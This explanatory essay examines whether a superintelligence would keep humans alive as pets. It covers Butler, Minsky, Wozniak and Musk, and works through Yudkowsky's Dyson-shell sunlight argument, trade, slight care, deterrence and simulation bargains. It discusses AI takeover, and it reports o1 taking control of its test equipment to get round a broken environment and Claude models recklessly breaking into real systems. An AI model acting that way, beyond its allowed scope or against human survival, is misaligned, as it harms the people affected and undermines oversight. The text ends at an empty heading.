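# Would a superintelligence keep humans as pets? The hope, and Yudkowsky's argument that it would not spare Earth's sunlight

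## Who has said that machines would keep humans as pets, and what they meant

The pets scenario is a possible future in which machines much smarter than people hold all the power and choose to keep humans alive and comfortable. The English writer Samuel Butler described something close to it in 1863. Reporters have since attributed versions of it to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk. The three disagreed about whether it would be good. The scenario raises the questions of whether such machines would keep humans alive and whether life as their pet would be worth wanting.

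A *superintelligence* is an AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually every domain, so a program that only wins at chess does not count. This definition follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The philosopher Robert Sparrow takes that book as a starting point in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023) and argues that people should not want to be the pets of such a machine, even if it is kind.

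An *indifferent superintelligence* is one whose goals give no weight, for or against, to what happens to humans. It could still cause enormous harm. In Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, an AI built to make paperclips uses its builders as raw material, without any ill will towards them.

*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that very different goals lead an AI to the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources and protecting itself. More energy makes almost any goal easier to reach, and an AI can reach almost no goal once someone has switched it off. *E/acc* is short for effective accelerationism, a movement that wants people to develop AI and other technology as fast as possible.

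### Butler's domesticated humans

In 1863 Butler published a letter, "Darwin among the Machines", in a New Zealand newspaper. He imagined machines improving until humans were to them what horses and dogs are to humans. He wrote that humans would continue to exist, and would probably be better off domesticated under the machines' kindly rule than in their present wild state. He based this on how people treat their own animals, which he thought was very kind on the whole.

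Butler named horses, dogs, cattle and sheep, and farmers raise the last two for slaughter. A species can be domesticated, and even well fed, by owners who don't intend to let its members live out their lives. Later speakers preferred the word "pet", which covers only the luckiest few of the animals that people keep.

Butler repeated the comfort in nearly the same words in *Erewhon*, his satirical novel of 1872, but this time he presented it as other people's opinion. The passage is somewhat contemptuous of the many who seem willing to accept "so dishonourable a future". It describes a choice between great suffering now and a gradual decline until humans rank no higher beside the machines than farm animals do beside humans. In this account, the decline is dangerous partly because it sounds pleasant. Both the hope and an early objection to it therefore come from Butler, and the objection concerns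 dignity rather than survival.

### Minsky's remark in *Life*

Most later writers quote a line from a 1970 *Life* magazine article, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." For that article, *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) profiled a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute and interviewed AI researchers about where the work was heading. The line came from Minsky, then 42 and a leading figure at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who supplied the most dramatic material.

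In the article, the sentence comes at the end of a long argument about losing control, though on its own it could pass for a joke or even reassurance. Darrach wrote that people already depended on computers to run telephone networks, power grids, airlines and food distribution, and that AI experts expected governments to hand over economic planning and military strategy as well. Minsky reportedly thought the machines were not guaranteed to act in human interests unless people found a way to ensure it, which would be hard. Programmers could instruct a computer to test its decisions for their value to human beings, but a computer able to write its own programs could presumably write one that cancelled the instruction, even without malice.

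Minsky then considered a machine that designs a better machine, which designs a better one in turn. He feared that this spiral "could get out of control", and he doubted that people could just switch such a machine off. If it ran the economy or defended the country, switching it off would be like cutting off the country's food supply, and would leave the United States at the mercy of the Soviet Union, whose AI work he put only about three years behind. If a computer in such a position ever ranked its own efficiency above its ethical duties, it could destroy the social order or humanity. Once computers had control, people might never get it back, and would survive "at their sufferance". Minsky's remark about pets describes what happens if things go wrong in this way and humanity then has some luck.

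Elsewhere in the same article, Minsky was far more cheerful. He thought automation could free billions of people from dull work and let them do much as they pleased. (Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, worried in reply that masses of people might succumb to "the diseases of leisure".) But Minsky was describing a future in which humans still ran things. The remark about pets describes a different future, and a reader who sees it in isolation can easily merge the two.

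There is also some doubt about whether Minsky said it. Muehlhauser (2016), a study of past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, collected complaints about Darrach's reporting. Bert Raphael, one of the heads of the robot project, told the historian Pamela McCorduck that many of the direct quotations "were imaginary or completely out of context", and that his team had never demonstrated anything to Darrach. McCorduck also recorded that Minsky wrote a long rebuttal denying quotations the article attributed to him. Another historian, Daniel Crevier, reported that Minsky vehemently denied forecasting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, and Minsky himself later called that quotation "made up".

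Darrach's errors on checkable points do not help his case. He misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also wrote that the robot could explore the moon for months at a time, though by Crevier's account it could barely get down a straight corridor.

The sentence about pets does not come up in any of the denials that Muehlhauser gathered. It may be accurate, garbled, or an invention that Minsky never specifically denied. Minsky had said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence within his lifetime, and the mathematician I. J. Good had described a spiral of self-improving machines in 1959. Minsky could therefore plausibly have had the general worry in 1970, but that is little evidence that he used these words. Darrach is the only source for them, so the quotation needs a "reportedly".

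Later use has also obscured the remark's original context. Sparrow presents it as Minsky's famous reply to a question about humanity's future relationship with computers, but Darrach records no such question. In Darrach's article, the remark is about computers that run the economy or the nuclear defences and have escaped human control, which is a narrower and darker subject. Sparrow does keep the sentence about surviving at the machines' sufferance, and his argument relies on it more than on the line about pets.

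### Wozniak's change of mind

Wozniak is the clearest case of someone who found the idea comforting. He had expected intelligent machines to end the human race, but in June 2015 he told a technology conference in Austin, Texas, that he had got over that fear. Snyder (2015), in *Apple's co-founder*, reported for *Fortune* that Wozniak said robots would one day be in charge and would probably treat humans much as humans treat dogs, and that this would "turn out really good for humans". He thought all of this was hundreds of years away.

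Wozniak went further in remarks that Clare reported for the technology site ITPro in *Steve Wozniak says humans will become robot pets*. He said that people want to be the family pet and be taken care of all the time. Since the idea came to him a few years earlier, he had been feeding his own dog filet steak and chicken every night, on the principle of "do unto others". He was obviously enjoying himself, and it would be unfair to read the talk as a worked-out theory, but he gave reasons that other people share.

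One was that machines cleverer than humans will realise that they need humans. This fits badly with the idea of humans as pets, because an owner can usually manage without a pet, whereas a farmer needs cattle and an employer needs staff. If machines did need people for something, people would have some bargaining power, at least until the machines found a substitute.

Wozniak relied more heavily on nature. He argued that the machines will be so smart that they will know they have to preserve it, and that humans are part of it. A very intelligent machine would presumably understand ecosystems better than any biologist does, including what destroying one would involve, but whether it would mind doing so depends on its goals. Humans have to preserve nature because they need air, water and food from it, and a machine that runs on electricity does not obviously share that need. Even a machine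 that valued nature might act like a park ranger, protecting the whole while culling whichever species is doing the most damage.

His remaining reason was that humans made the machines: "We're at least the gods originally." Wozniak seems to have had something like gratitude or reverence in mind. Machines might feel this towards their makers if the makers managed to build it in, or if it arose by some other route, which he did not describe. All of his reasons start from how much the machines will know, but he needed a reason to think they would want the right things.

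### Musk's house cat

Musk used the same image at about the same time, and he disliked it. In a 2015 interview with the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, he compared humans under a superintelligence to pet Labradors. Snyder called this a warning but quoted only the words "pet Labradors". Musk could equally have meant that becoming pets was the danger or that it was the fortunate outcome and the danger was something worse, as in Minsky's reported remark.

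Musk's meaning was clearer a year later, when he said at the Code Conference in California in June 2016, "I don't love the idea of being a house cat, but what's the solution?" He proposed a brain implant. He argued that the brain's older limbic system, which handles much of emotion and drive, and its cortex, which does most of the planning, work together well enough for a third, digital layer to join them. ScienceAlert reported that he called this layer a "neural lace", the science-fiction novelist Iain M. Banks's term for a mesh that grows into the brain, and suggested that doctors might one day inject it through the jugular vein to avoid surgery. That week he wrote on Twitter that creating a neural lace was what really mattered if humanity was to achieve symbiosis with machines.

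ScienceAlert described life as a house pet as the "best case scenario", with nuclear destruction by the machines as the worst. The ranking is the reporter's, and the article does not quote Musk making it, but it fits the way he talked. He offered no plan for making the machines kinder owners, and seems to have taken the cat's comfort more or less for granted. The gap in ability between the cat and its owners bothered him, and he saw the implant as a way to close it. If implants failed to keep pace with the machines, humans would be house cats again, though slightly cleverer ones. Musk and Wozniak therefore described much the same future within a year of each other, but Musk was looking for a way to avoid it, while Wozniak had started buying steak for his dog.

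### Three claims that people run together

People who say that humanity will be all right under superintelligent machines may mean any of three things, and they often switch between them.

*Machines will leave humans alone because space is large.* The claim is that the solar system holds so much energy and material that a superintelligence would have no use for Earth's small share. The argument doesn't depend on kindness, so if it were true, it would apply even to an indifferent superintelligence. But the humans would not be pets, because nobody would feed or look after them. None of the four men above argued this.

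*Machines will keep humans because they care about them or are curious about them.* This is the pets scenario proper, and it includes Butler's kindly masters and Wozniak's robots, which respect nature and their makers. Whether the machines keep humans depends on their motives and hardly at all on how much room there is, just as whether someone keeps a cat depends on whether they like cats, not on the size of their home.

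The claim that being kept would be good is a value judgement, and it can be false even if the machines are devoted owners. Wozniak accepted it cheerfully. Butler's word "dishonourable" and Musk's distaste for the idea of being a house cat count against it. Sparrow and Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, object to it more fully.

These claims need to be kept separate because evidence for one is often not evidence for another. For example, proving that superintelligences would be fond of humans would not answer Musk's complaint. The complaint would have no practical importance if someone proved that superintelligences would never give up any energy for humanity's sake.

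The best-known attack on the optimists is *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superintelligence. He argues against e/accs who expect Earth to be safe because the solar system is so large. He never mentions pets, but in an addendum he describes how readers changed the subject. When told that superintelligences would not give up sunlight for no reason, they answered that the machines would love humans like parents. He complained that if he had begun by arguing against parental love, somebody would have told him that it didn't matter because the solar system is large.

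Yudkowsky does not think that AI developers can make a superintelligence care about humanity, but in this essay he only asserts it, and he calls the case for it "a different and longer argument". So a reader could accept his whole argument about sunlight and still hope, like Wozniak, for a fond owner. But that reader could no longer count on the size of the solar system as a reason for a superintelligence to spare humans if it wasn't fond of them.

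## Why an indifferent superintelligence would not leave Earth its sunlight

Yudkowsky set out to answer the e/acc claim that Earth will be safe because the solar system is so large. The claim sounds like common sense, since whoever owned the rest of the solar system would hardly miss one small planet.

Yudkowsky's argument depends on what a superintelligence might do with the Sun. It might build a *Dyson shell*, a hypothetical structure of collectors around a star that captures nearly all its light. Most versions of the shell, named after the physicist Freeman Dyson, are swarms of separate satellites rather than a solid ball. The collectors would use the light's energy and then release it as infrared heat. A planet outside the shell would still get warmth but no daylight, and its plants would die. To spare Earth, the superintelligence would have to leave a hole in the shell that always pointed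 at it.

### Earth's share of the sunlight

The cost of the hole is easy to work out. By the time sunlight reaches Earth's distance from the Sun, d, it has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². Earth, with radius R, blocks a disc of area πR². Its share of the light is therefore

πR² / 4πd² = R² / (4d²)

Earth has a radius of 6.4 million metres and orbits 150 billion metres from the Sun, so it intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compared asking a superintelligence to spare this light to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, for $77 of his $170 billion.

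Yudkowsky accepts the e/accs' premise that Earth's needs are tiny, but he denies that this gives an AI any reason to meet them. An AI that leaves a gap for Earth's sunlight has slightly less energy for everything else it wants, and it gets nothing in return unless it likes something that lives on Earth.

An AI could harvest both the Sun and Earth's biosphere, Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?*, so richer resources elsewhere would not lead it to spare Earth. Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had already made this argument before the two wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In the book's online supplement, *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* compares the situation to that of chimpanzees. Humans already had plenty of land but destroyed chimpanzee habitat anyway, mostly without malice,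 because they could take that land too.

### What Arnault's billions explain

The Arnault analogy is meant to show only that people buy things almost entirely because they want them, and very little because they are rich. If Arnault wanted a $77 cookie, he would buy it, but Yudkowsky notes that he could buy himself a $77 Lego set with far less money in the bank than Arnault's $170 billion. Even if Arnault spent his fortune at random, $77 at a time, he would run out after about 2.2 billion purchases, and there are many more possible purchases than that. Yudkowsky and Soares give a more everyday example in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, another page of the supplement. You could easily keep a pile of forty-one stones in your house, but you almost certainly don't.

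Readers quickly objected that Arnault gives to charity. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay put his giving at around $100 million, more than a million times the $77, so anyone who guessed that such a rich man would spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Another commenter proposed an analogy they thought was fairer. In it, you start a company that makes $77 a year, Arnault seizes it and grows it until it makes $170 billion a year, and you ask him to keep paying you the $77 so that you don't starve. The real Arnault would probably agree to that request.

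According to another commenter, Yudkowsky addressed charity in an earlier version on Twitter, using Bill Gates as the example. Gates gives away a great deal of money, but he gives it to causes he has chosen and won't send you some just because you would like it. This reply seems right, since a billionaire's donations are evidence of what he wants and support the claim that giving depends on what the giver wants. But the example was badly chosen, because readers know that humans often want to help, and they apply that knowledge to a machine about which they know nothing of the kind. (The commenter with the pension analogy conceded that it might not apply.) The argument from size still fails, though the objection suggests that a very small but real concern for human survival among an AI's goals might be enough.

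### Why trade does not guarantee survival

Humans might hope to trade something for their sunlight. Yudkowsky compares this to getting $77 from Arnault by selling him an Oreo. Arnault may want an Oreo, and may even value it at more than $77, but he won't pay that much if he can buy one for less elsewhere.

Economists have a well-known reason to be more hopeful, called *comparative advantage*. David Ricardo showed that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, the country of Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hotdogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Each country wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns.

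| | Hours without trade | Hours with trade |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 18 on hotdogs + 8 on buns = 26 | 9 on hotdogs + 16 on buns = 25 |
| Sylvania | 30 on hotdogs + 20 on buns = 50 | 45 on hotdogs = 45 |

With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hotdogs, Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hotdogs. Both end up with what they wanted and work less. This is possible because Sylvania is slower at making both foods, but by a smaller margin for hotdogs. In the time it takes to make one hotdog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns, while Sylvania could make only 1.5. Both countries gain at any exchange rate between those two, such as the two buns per hotdog here.

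The theorem of comparative advantage is correct, but it assumes that both countries continue to exist. It concerns how they should divide the work and doesn't guarantee the weaker one a minimum income. Horses could still pull things after the tractor arrived, but on many farms their work was no longer worth the cost of their hay. The economist Tyler Cowen raised the puzzle on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in *Does the theory of comparative advantage apply to horses?* (2012), which included a passage saying that many draft horses were slaughtered as machines replaced them. A commenter on Sherrinford's *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* (2024), a reply to Yudkowsky, put the number of horses in America at around 20 million in 1912 and 4.5 million in 1959.

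The same commenter objected to Yudkowsky's line about glue factories because the number of horses has since recovered to more than 6 million. The commenter attributes the recovery to people enjoying riding. If so, many of today's horses are alive because humans are fond of them, as in the pets scenario, which has little to do with the value of their labour.

Sherrinford finds a different fault in the comparison, which is that horses never traded. In Ricardo's model, a deal that a country accepts can't leave it worse off, because the country could have refused and lived on what it makes itself, an option horses don't have. Sherrinford imagines a version of the model in which the dictator of England conquers Portugal and orders the Portuguese to make wine or cloth. The dictator would still want an efficient division of labour, but whether the Portuguese benefited would depend on the dictator's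 preferences.

Humans would therefore need to produce enough to cover their upkeep, and be able to keep the land and sunlight they live on. If Freedonia could replace Sylvania's workers with its own, the same 45 hours would yield 75 hotdogs instead of 45, and Freedonia wouldn't owe anyone buns. Yudkowsky gives the European settlement of the Americas as a real example. Europeans could have grown richer by trading peacefully with Native Americans, but the land may have been worth at least as much to them as its owners' labour. He thinks it would be odd if humans could use $77 of sunlight to produce more of what a superintelligence values than the superintelligence could produce itself.

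Human help might even have negative value to a superintelligence. One of Sherrinford's commenters asks what you should pay a toddler who offers to make dinner from $77 worth of ingredients. You would probably pay the toddler not to help, because of the supervision required and the food that would be ruined.

*AGI will not make labor worthless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AIs will be imperfect substitutes for people, whereas engines could replace horses completely. It also argues that people will own the AIs and spend some of the proceeds on things that humans make. This may be a good forecast for an economy that humans still run, but in the pets scenario the machines hold all the power and people no longer own them.

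### Whether any AI would want all the energy

An AI content with a few gigawatts would never build a Dyson shell. Yudkowsky admits that his argument needs at least one superintelligence that wants more, and he gives several reasons to expect one.

The simplest reason to expect an AI that wants Earth's sunlight is commercial. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. If OpenAI gave up, Meta or some other company would carry on. Plenty of people stop working once they have made a million dollars, but others, such as Elon Musk, keep going. Easygoing AIs therefore matter little, because an AI that wants the sunlight will take it. Yudkowsky thinks an international treaty against developing superintelligence could change this, but the ordinary course of business won't.

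His next reason is that tenacity comes with ability. The chess program Stockfish fights for every pawn, without anything like passion, because its search for winning positions leads it to. Yudkowsky says a version that played as well but gave away a pawn or two would be harder to build, because someone would have to add the generosity. He sees the same tenacity in a 2024 test of OpenAI's model o1. The model was supposed to break into a computer and retrieve a piece of text, but a fault had stopped that computer from starting. It searched the network, found a second fault that let it control the test equipment, and started a fresh copy of the target computer with an instruction to print the text. OpenAI had trained o1 by rewarding reasoning that reached correct answers, which had taught it to notice mistakes, back up and try another way. Yudkowsky thinks these habits are a large part of tenacity.

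The best counterexample came from a LessWrong commenter who described HexHex, a program that plays the board game Hex. Its makers trained it only to maximise its chance of winning, and it drags out games once it has a winning position. When they penalised slow wins, the penalty either made no difference or made the program play worse. Another commenter added that AlphaGo, the Go program, often gives away points late in a game it is certain to win, and finishes half a point ahead when it could have won by more. In both cases the simpler design produced this relaxed play, and an incentive to hurry would have to be added.

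This weakens the claim about Stockfish, but it is less reassuring than it seems. HexHex lets up only when it is sure of winning, and its opponent still loses. Certainty is also harder to reach in the world than on a small board. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence whose only goal is to paint one car red. It could always spend more energy checking that the car was red and defending it against anyone who might paint it blue. They also argue that an AI trained by present methods would have many goals, and that one insatiable goal is enough to make its goals as a whole insatiable. Humans, for example, want only so much oxygen, but that does not limit their other wants.

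Yudkowsky argues that an AI that settles for "enough" might still build one that doesn't. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, he and Soares describe a very lazy person who sees an easy way to create a hard-working mind and hand over all the work. The lazy person doesn't mind, because the job gets done. Yudkowsky and Soares admit in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* that stories like this simplify the more technical claim that "push the world in this direction" is a simpler and more stable basis for planning than "push, but not too hard, and build nothing that pushes harder". The story establishes only that laziness doesn't rule out a tireless successor. Whether an AI would build one depends on how it would choose among several options that were all good enough, which nobody knows.

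In *On Eating the Sun* (2025), Jessica Taylor reaches a similar conclusion without appealing to chess. Taylor argues that the Sun holds the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, and that advanced AIs will convert at least half of it into machines and fuel, probably within 10,000 years. If the AIs compete, those with more machines will beat those with fewer. If they act together, they will still want computing power for research, and they can convert the machines into something else later. The competitive case is more convincing, because AIs that hold back would tend to lose to rivals that don't. The cooperative case assumes that the AIs want ever more computation, which is close to the point in dispute.

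Evidence from 2026 supports the part about tenacity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examined Claude models that had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. It found that the models were reckless, meaning that they kept trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. One of them looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number it needed. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercises, so the incidents are not evidence that the models would seek energy without limit.

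### What it would cost to keep people alive

A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts. Yudkowsky points out that this is a fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth. Earth intercepts roughly 200,000 times as much. Growing food takes a good deal more energy than bodies use, but the conclusion would hold even if the requirement were many times larger. An AI that wanted humans to live could sustain all of them on a small fraction of Earth's sunlight, regardless of the size of the solar system.

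The e/acc argument therefore fails, because whether an AI spares Earth's sunlight depends on whether it cares about humans, not on the size of the solar system. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a superintelligence would provide the 800 gigawatts only if it preferred this to every other use of that power. Similarly, most people could keep the nearest anthill supplied with sugar for almost nothing, but very few do.

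Keeping humans as pets, indoors and under lamps, would take far less energy than leaving Earth its daylight. A superintelligence that was fond of people but not of forests or oceans might well keep them that way.

The $77 figure also understates what it would take to leave Earth its daylight. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that a hole in the shell would not be enough, because the shell has to get rid of its waste heat. Earth would receive its usual sunlight through the hole and a similar amount of energy as infrared from the collectors around it. Doubling the energy that a planet absorbs raises its absolute temperature by about 19 percent, which for Earth is around 50 °C. The shell's owner would have to aim the heat elsewhere or shade Earth from it. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the hole would have to follow Earth around the Sun, which is awkward because collectors nearer the Sun orbit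 faster than Earth does. They think all this is probably possible but would take effort. The commenter thought the extra effort would still be small for a superintelligence. Even so, Earth would not survive through neglect, because somebody would have to design the shell to spare it.

### What Yudkowsky claims to have proved

Yudkowsky says he is refuting one step in an argument, from "the solar system is large" to "superintelligences will leave humanity alone even if they are not aligned", meaning even if their goals don't match human ones. His refutation is persuasive. He concludes only that *if* superintelligences don't care about you, they won't spare you the sunlight. His weakest premise is that some AI will want all the energy, which he supports with analogies and a forecast about companies.

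One commenter complained that Yudkowsky had shown only that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee trade, not that an AI would choose to take what it wanted, given that conflict has its own downsides. Another pointed out that the Sun is a tiny part of what a superintelligence could eventually reach, which makes Earth's share smaller still. Others thought the condition was obvious and the interesting question was whether it would hold. A defender replied that the full case for extinction has three parts: people will build superintelligence, it won't value them, and it will kill them. The essay answers one objection to the inference that a superintelligence that doesn't value people will kill them.

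## Reasons a superintelligence might keep humans alive anyway

Yudkowsky's argument about sunlight applies only to an AI that gives no weight to what happens to humans. Many of his critics accept the argument but doubt that a real superintelligence would be so indifferent. Others think even a selfish one would have reasons to leave humans alone.

### Slight care

An AI would have *slight care* for humans if it gave their survival or wishes a very small weight among its goals. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known case for expecting this in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources by killing humans. If so, even slight care would outweigh the gain.

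People willingly spend more than a trillionth of their resources on things they barely care about. Christiano put that share for all of humanity at about $100 a year, and noted that societies would pay far more to protect the environment or to respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He thinks minds form their preferences messily, and that there are many ways an AI could come to care a little about the civilisation that made it. He knew of no plausible account of AI psychology on which anyone could be confident that it wouldn't.

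In a second exchange with Soares, Christiano narrowed the claim to caring about what existing weak creatures want. Humans are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, and he thinks they would spend more than a millionth of their resources on what such creatures want. Yudkowsky had traced human kindness to many accidents in human history. Christiano replied that if so many separate things can produce kindness, it is probably less of a fluke. AI training might add other causes, since models learn by imitating people and do better in training if they treat people well.

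Christiano was more persuaded by the counterargument that evolution shaped humans while they were still fairly stupid, whereas developers will keep training an AI after it is smart enough to manage without habits of kindness. But he thought this further training would remove the kindness only if kindness made the AI do worse in training.

Soares replied that making an AI care about humans even a tiny bit, in a way that survives as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as solving the entire alignment problem. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something *like* humans. But people who want to preserve nature might still change it deeply, for example to stop wild animals suffering, and an AI with a similar attitude to people might keep an improved copy of humanity, which Soares counts as killing us.

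Much of the disagreement between Soares and Christiano is about how hard it is to help someone in a way they would recognise as help. Soares said he might pay $5 to give all the world's fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could turn them into creatures that understood friendship. He also asked whether an AI that wanted to satisfy a baby's preferences would let the baby grow up. Christiano thought this made kindness sound stranger than it is. He argued that if people were trying to help a weaker species that could talk, and it hated their plan, most people would try something else. By the end of the discussion, Soares had moved somewhat towards thinking that an AI would warp existing humans instead of killing them.

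Christiano seems right that nobody can justify being nearly certain that an AI wouldn't care about humans at all. But humans are only one example of a mind that cares about weaker creatures, and plenty of people wish chickens well but eat them anyway because they care more about cheap meat. Whether slight care would save humans therefore depends on how much the AI would have to give up to spare them.

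### What slight care would buy

Suppose an AI would give up at most one trillionth of everything it will ever control to keep Earth habitable. If it only ever controlled the Sun, it would not spare the sunlight, because Earth needs 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, which is more than one trillionth. If it controlled the whole reachable universe, Earth's share would be smaller "by a factor of 10^20 or something", as a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay put it, and would fall well within the AI's limit.

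| What the AI gives up | Share of its resources | Is a trillionth enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Earth's sunlight, if it has only the Sun | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | No, it is about 450 times too little |
| Earth's sunlight, if it has the reachable universe | about 4.5 × 10⁻³⁰ | Yes, about 2 × 10¹⁷ times over |
| Christiano's estimate, which is mostly the cost of delay | 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁹ | Just enough at best, 1,000 times too little at worst |

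In the last row, the AI gives up much more because keeping Earth livable forces it to build more slowly at first, and that delay matters more than the lost sunlight. Because the universe is expanding, every delay puts some distant galaxies permanently out of the AI's reach. Christiano guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. Soares also counts living things as fuel, and recalled that burning a square metre of the biosphere releases about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. An AI could use that energy to launch its probes sooner, though Christiano considers this gain negligible compared with the month's delay.

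In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, says he thinks preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's resources. Keeping people in shelters while the oceans boiled would take less, and keeping them as *uploads*, digital emulations of their brains, would take less still, which might be around a trillionth. The AI in the illustration could therefore probably support the uploads but might not be able to preserve the planet.

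Greenblatt also describes cases in which an AI that cared slightly about humans would still not protect them, even though doing so would take few of its resources. An impatient AI might be willing to give up more than a millionth of its resources to avoid a month's delay. Several AIs might be racing to expand, and any that stopped to protect humans would lose a large share of resources to the others. Or an AI might neglect to do it. People and organisations are bad at pursuing small aims that need few resources and are unrelated to their main business, and he thinks it possible, though unlikely, that AIs would be too.

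### Whether killing would cost more than trading

An AI might also spare humans because attacking them is more trouble than it is worth. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argued that an AI that wanted to take people apart for their atoms would have to overcome their resistance and whatever laws protected them. It would also get a reputation for violence among other AIs, which might then fear it or refuse to deal with it, and it would gain only some very common atoms. The commenter noted that the United States could easily occupy Costa Rica, but that the occupation would cost more than it was worth.

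This argument applies even if the AI is not kind. The commenter imagined a man who cares only about himself but would look much like any other citizen, because he obeys the law to keep trading partners and allies and stay out of prison.

One reply was that killing humans might take almost no effort. Yudkowsky has often described a scenario in which a superintelligence designs a virus, or cell-sized machines, that spread around the world unnoticed and then kill everyone at once. The commenter answered that such technology would probably arrive gradually, in a world that had already built defences against it, and that some people might have become uploads, which no virus can infect. Nobody in the exchange had a theory of how fast an AI's abilities would grow, so neither side could settle the question.

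Leaving humans alive is also risky because, as Soares points out, people who have built one superintelligence could build another that might threaten the first. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could guard against this using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* suggested assigning several superintelligent police to each human, which would take few resources compared with keeping the human alive.

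The more serious difficulty is that the AIs could agree to change the law. Suppose they get rich peacefully, so that they produce everything and humans live on investments and taxes. The AIs would all be better off under a system that paid humans nothing, and would only have to coordinate to introduce it. The commenter who had made the case for trade doubted that they would divide humans from machines. They might instead divide workers from owners, which would set some AIs against others, and an AI that helped rob one group might worry about being in the next. The critic replied that sufficiently advanced AIs could foresee whether the theft would later hurt them, and would probably conclude that it wouldn't. There is some historical support for the critic's view. A commenter on Soares's post observed that the European colonial powers fought one another constantly and still took over other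 people's countries.

Bargaining looks more promising before any machine has that much power. The law professor Peter Salib says in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* that powerless agents with no cooperative option are left with "the uncooperative one". An AI strong enough to attempt a takeover but unsure of succeeding might therefore accept a deal if people offered one. In the pets scenario, the machines have already won and human resistance can no longer hurt them. An AI that didn't care about humans would then spare them only because of what other powerful beings might think.

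### Whether someone might be watching

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argued that a superintelligence might one day meet others, built by aliens, which would judge whether to trust it by how it had treated its makers. The commenter also objected to Yudkowsky's comparison with selling Arnault an Oreo, because an AI has only one parent civilisation and couldn't get the same thing elsewhere. In *Message to Any Future AI* (2021), Alexey Turchin addresses an unfriendly AI directly and offers it several selfish reasons not to exterminate humanity.

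Sceptics replied that alien AIs might not think worse of a machine for destroying something that could never have retaliated. The commenter also accepted that an AI worried only about aliens could fake evidence that it had preserved its makers.

The makers of a simulation would be harder to fool, because they could see everything inside it. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (September 2024), Matolcsi proposes a plan that relies on an AI being unsure whether it is in a simulation. Matolcsi traces the idea to a message that Rolf Nelson sent to an online discussion list in 2007, and Bostrom later discussed it in *Superintelligence* under the name "anthropic capture". The plan starts from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which history constantly splits into branches that all exist. In some branches, humans build a superintelligence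 safely. They then run many simulations of AIs that have just taken over, and reward each one that spares its humans with planets in the real universe. An AI that has just taken over can't tell whether it is real or simulated, so it has a reason to spare its humans in either case.

In a simplified example, humans keep control in one branch out of ten, and in each of the other nine an AI gives up one planet's worth of resources by sparing Earth. The humans who keep control could give the AI ten planets in return, which is very little for a civilisation that owns a galaxy, and the AI would be slightly better off on average than if it had not spared Earth.

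The commenters objected to almost every part of the plan. Wei Dai argued that people today can't bind their descendants to give up the planets. Matolcsi wanted to commit now because a million years after surviving he might no longer feel like giving them up. Wei Dai compared this to a child vowing to spend any future fortune on comic books. Matolcsi replied that an adult would probably keep such a promise if it cost only a hundred-millionth of the fortune. Another commenter, Buck, preferred to promise only to think carefully about the plan later.

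Lucius Bushnaq pointed out that AIs can run simulations too. An AI that had wiped out humanity could simulate so many young AIs in worlds where sparing humans earned nothing that any young AI would think it was probably in one of those worlds. Matolcsi answered that simulations take few resources compared with the rewards, so the AI would have to outbid humans who value Earth far more than the AI values one planet.

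Soares, who comments as So8res, doubted that the survivors would have enough resources to trade for our survival. The people most likely to rescue us are those whose history split from ours very late, but if our branch was already doomed at that point, almost all of theirs are doomed too. Branches that split off earlier contain more survivors, but those survivors care less about us and have many more failed worlds to rescue. If survivors were rarer than about one in 2⁷⁵, even their whole universe would not be enough to trade for a single star.

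The plan is more coherent than it sounds, but it depends on an AI reasoning in a particular way about worlds it can never visit. Soares also finds it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, and he does not rule out that humanity might end up in an alien zoo. That would be close to the pets scenario, except that the AI would sell the humans to aliens instead of keeping them itself.

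### Dogs, wolves and cheaper substitutes

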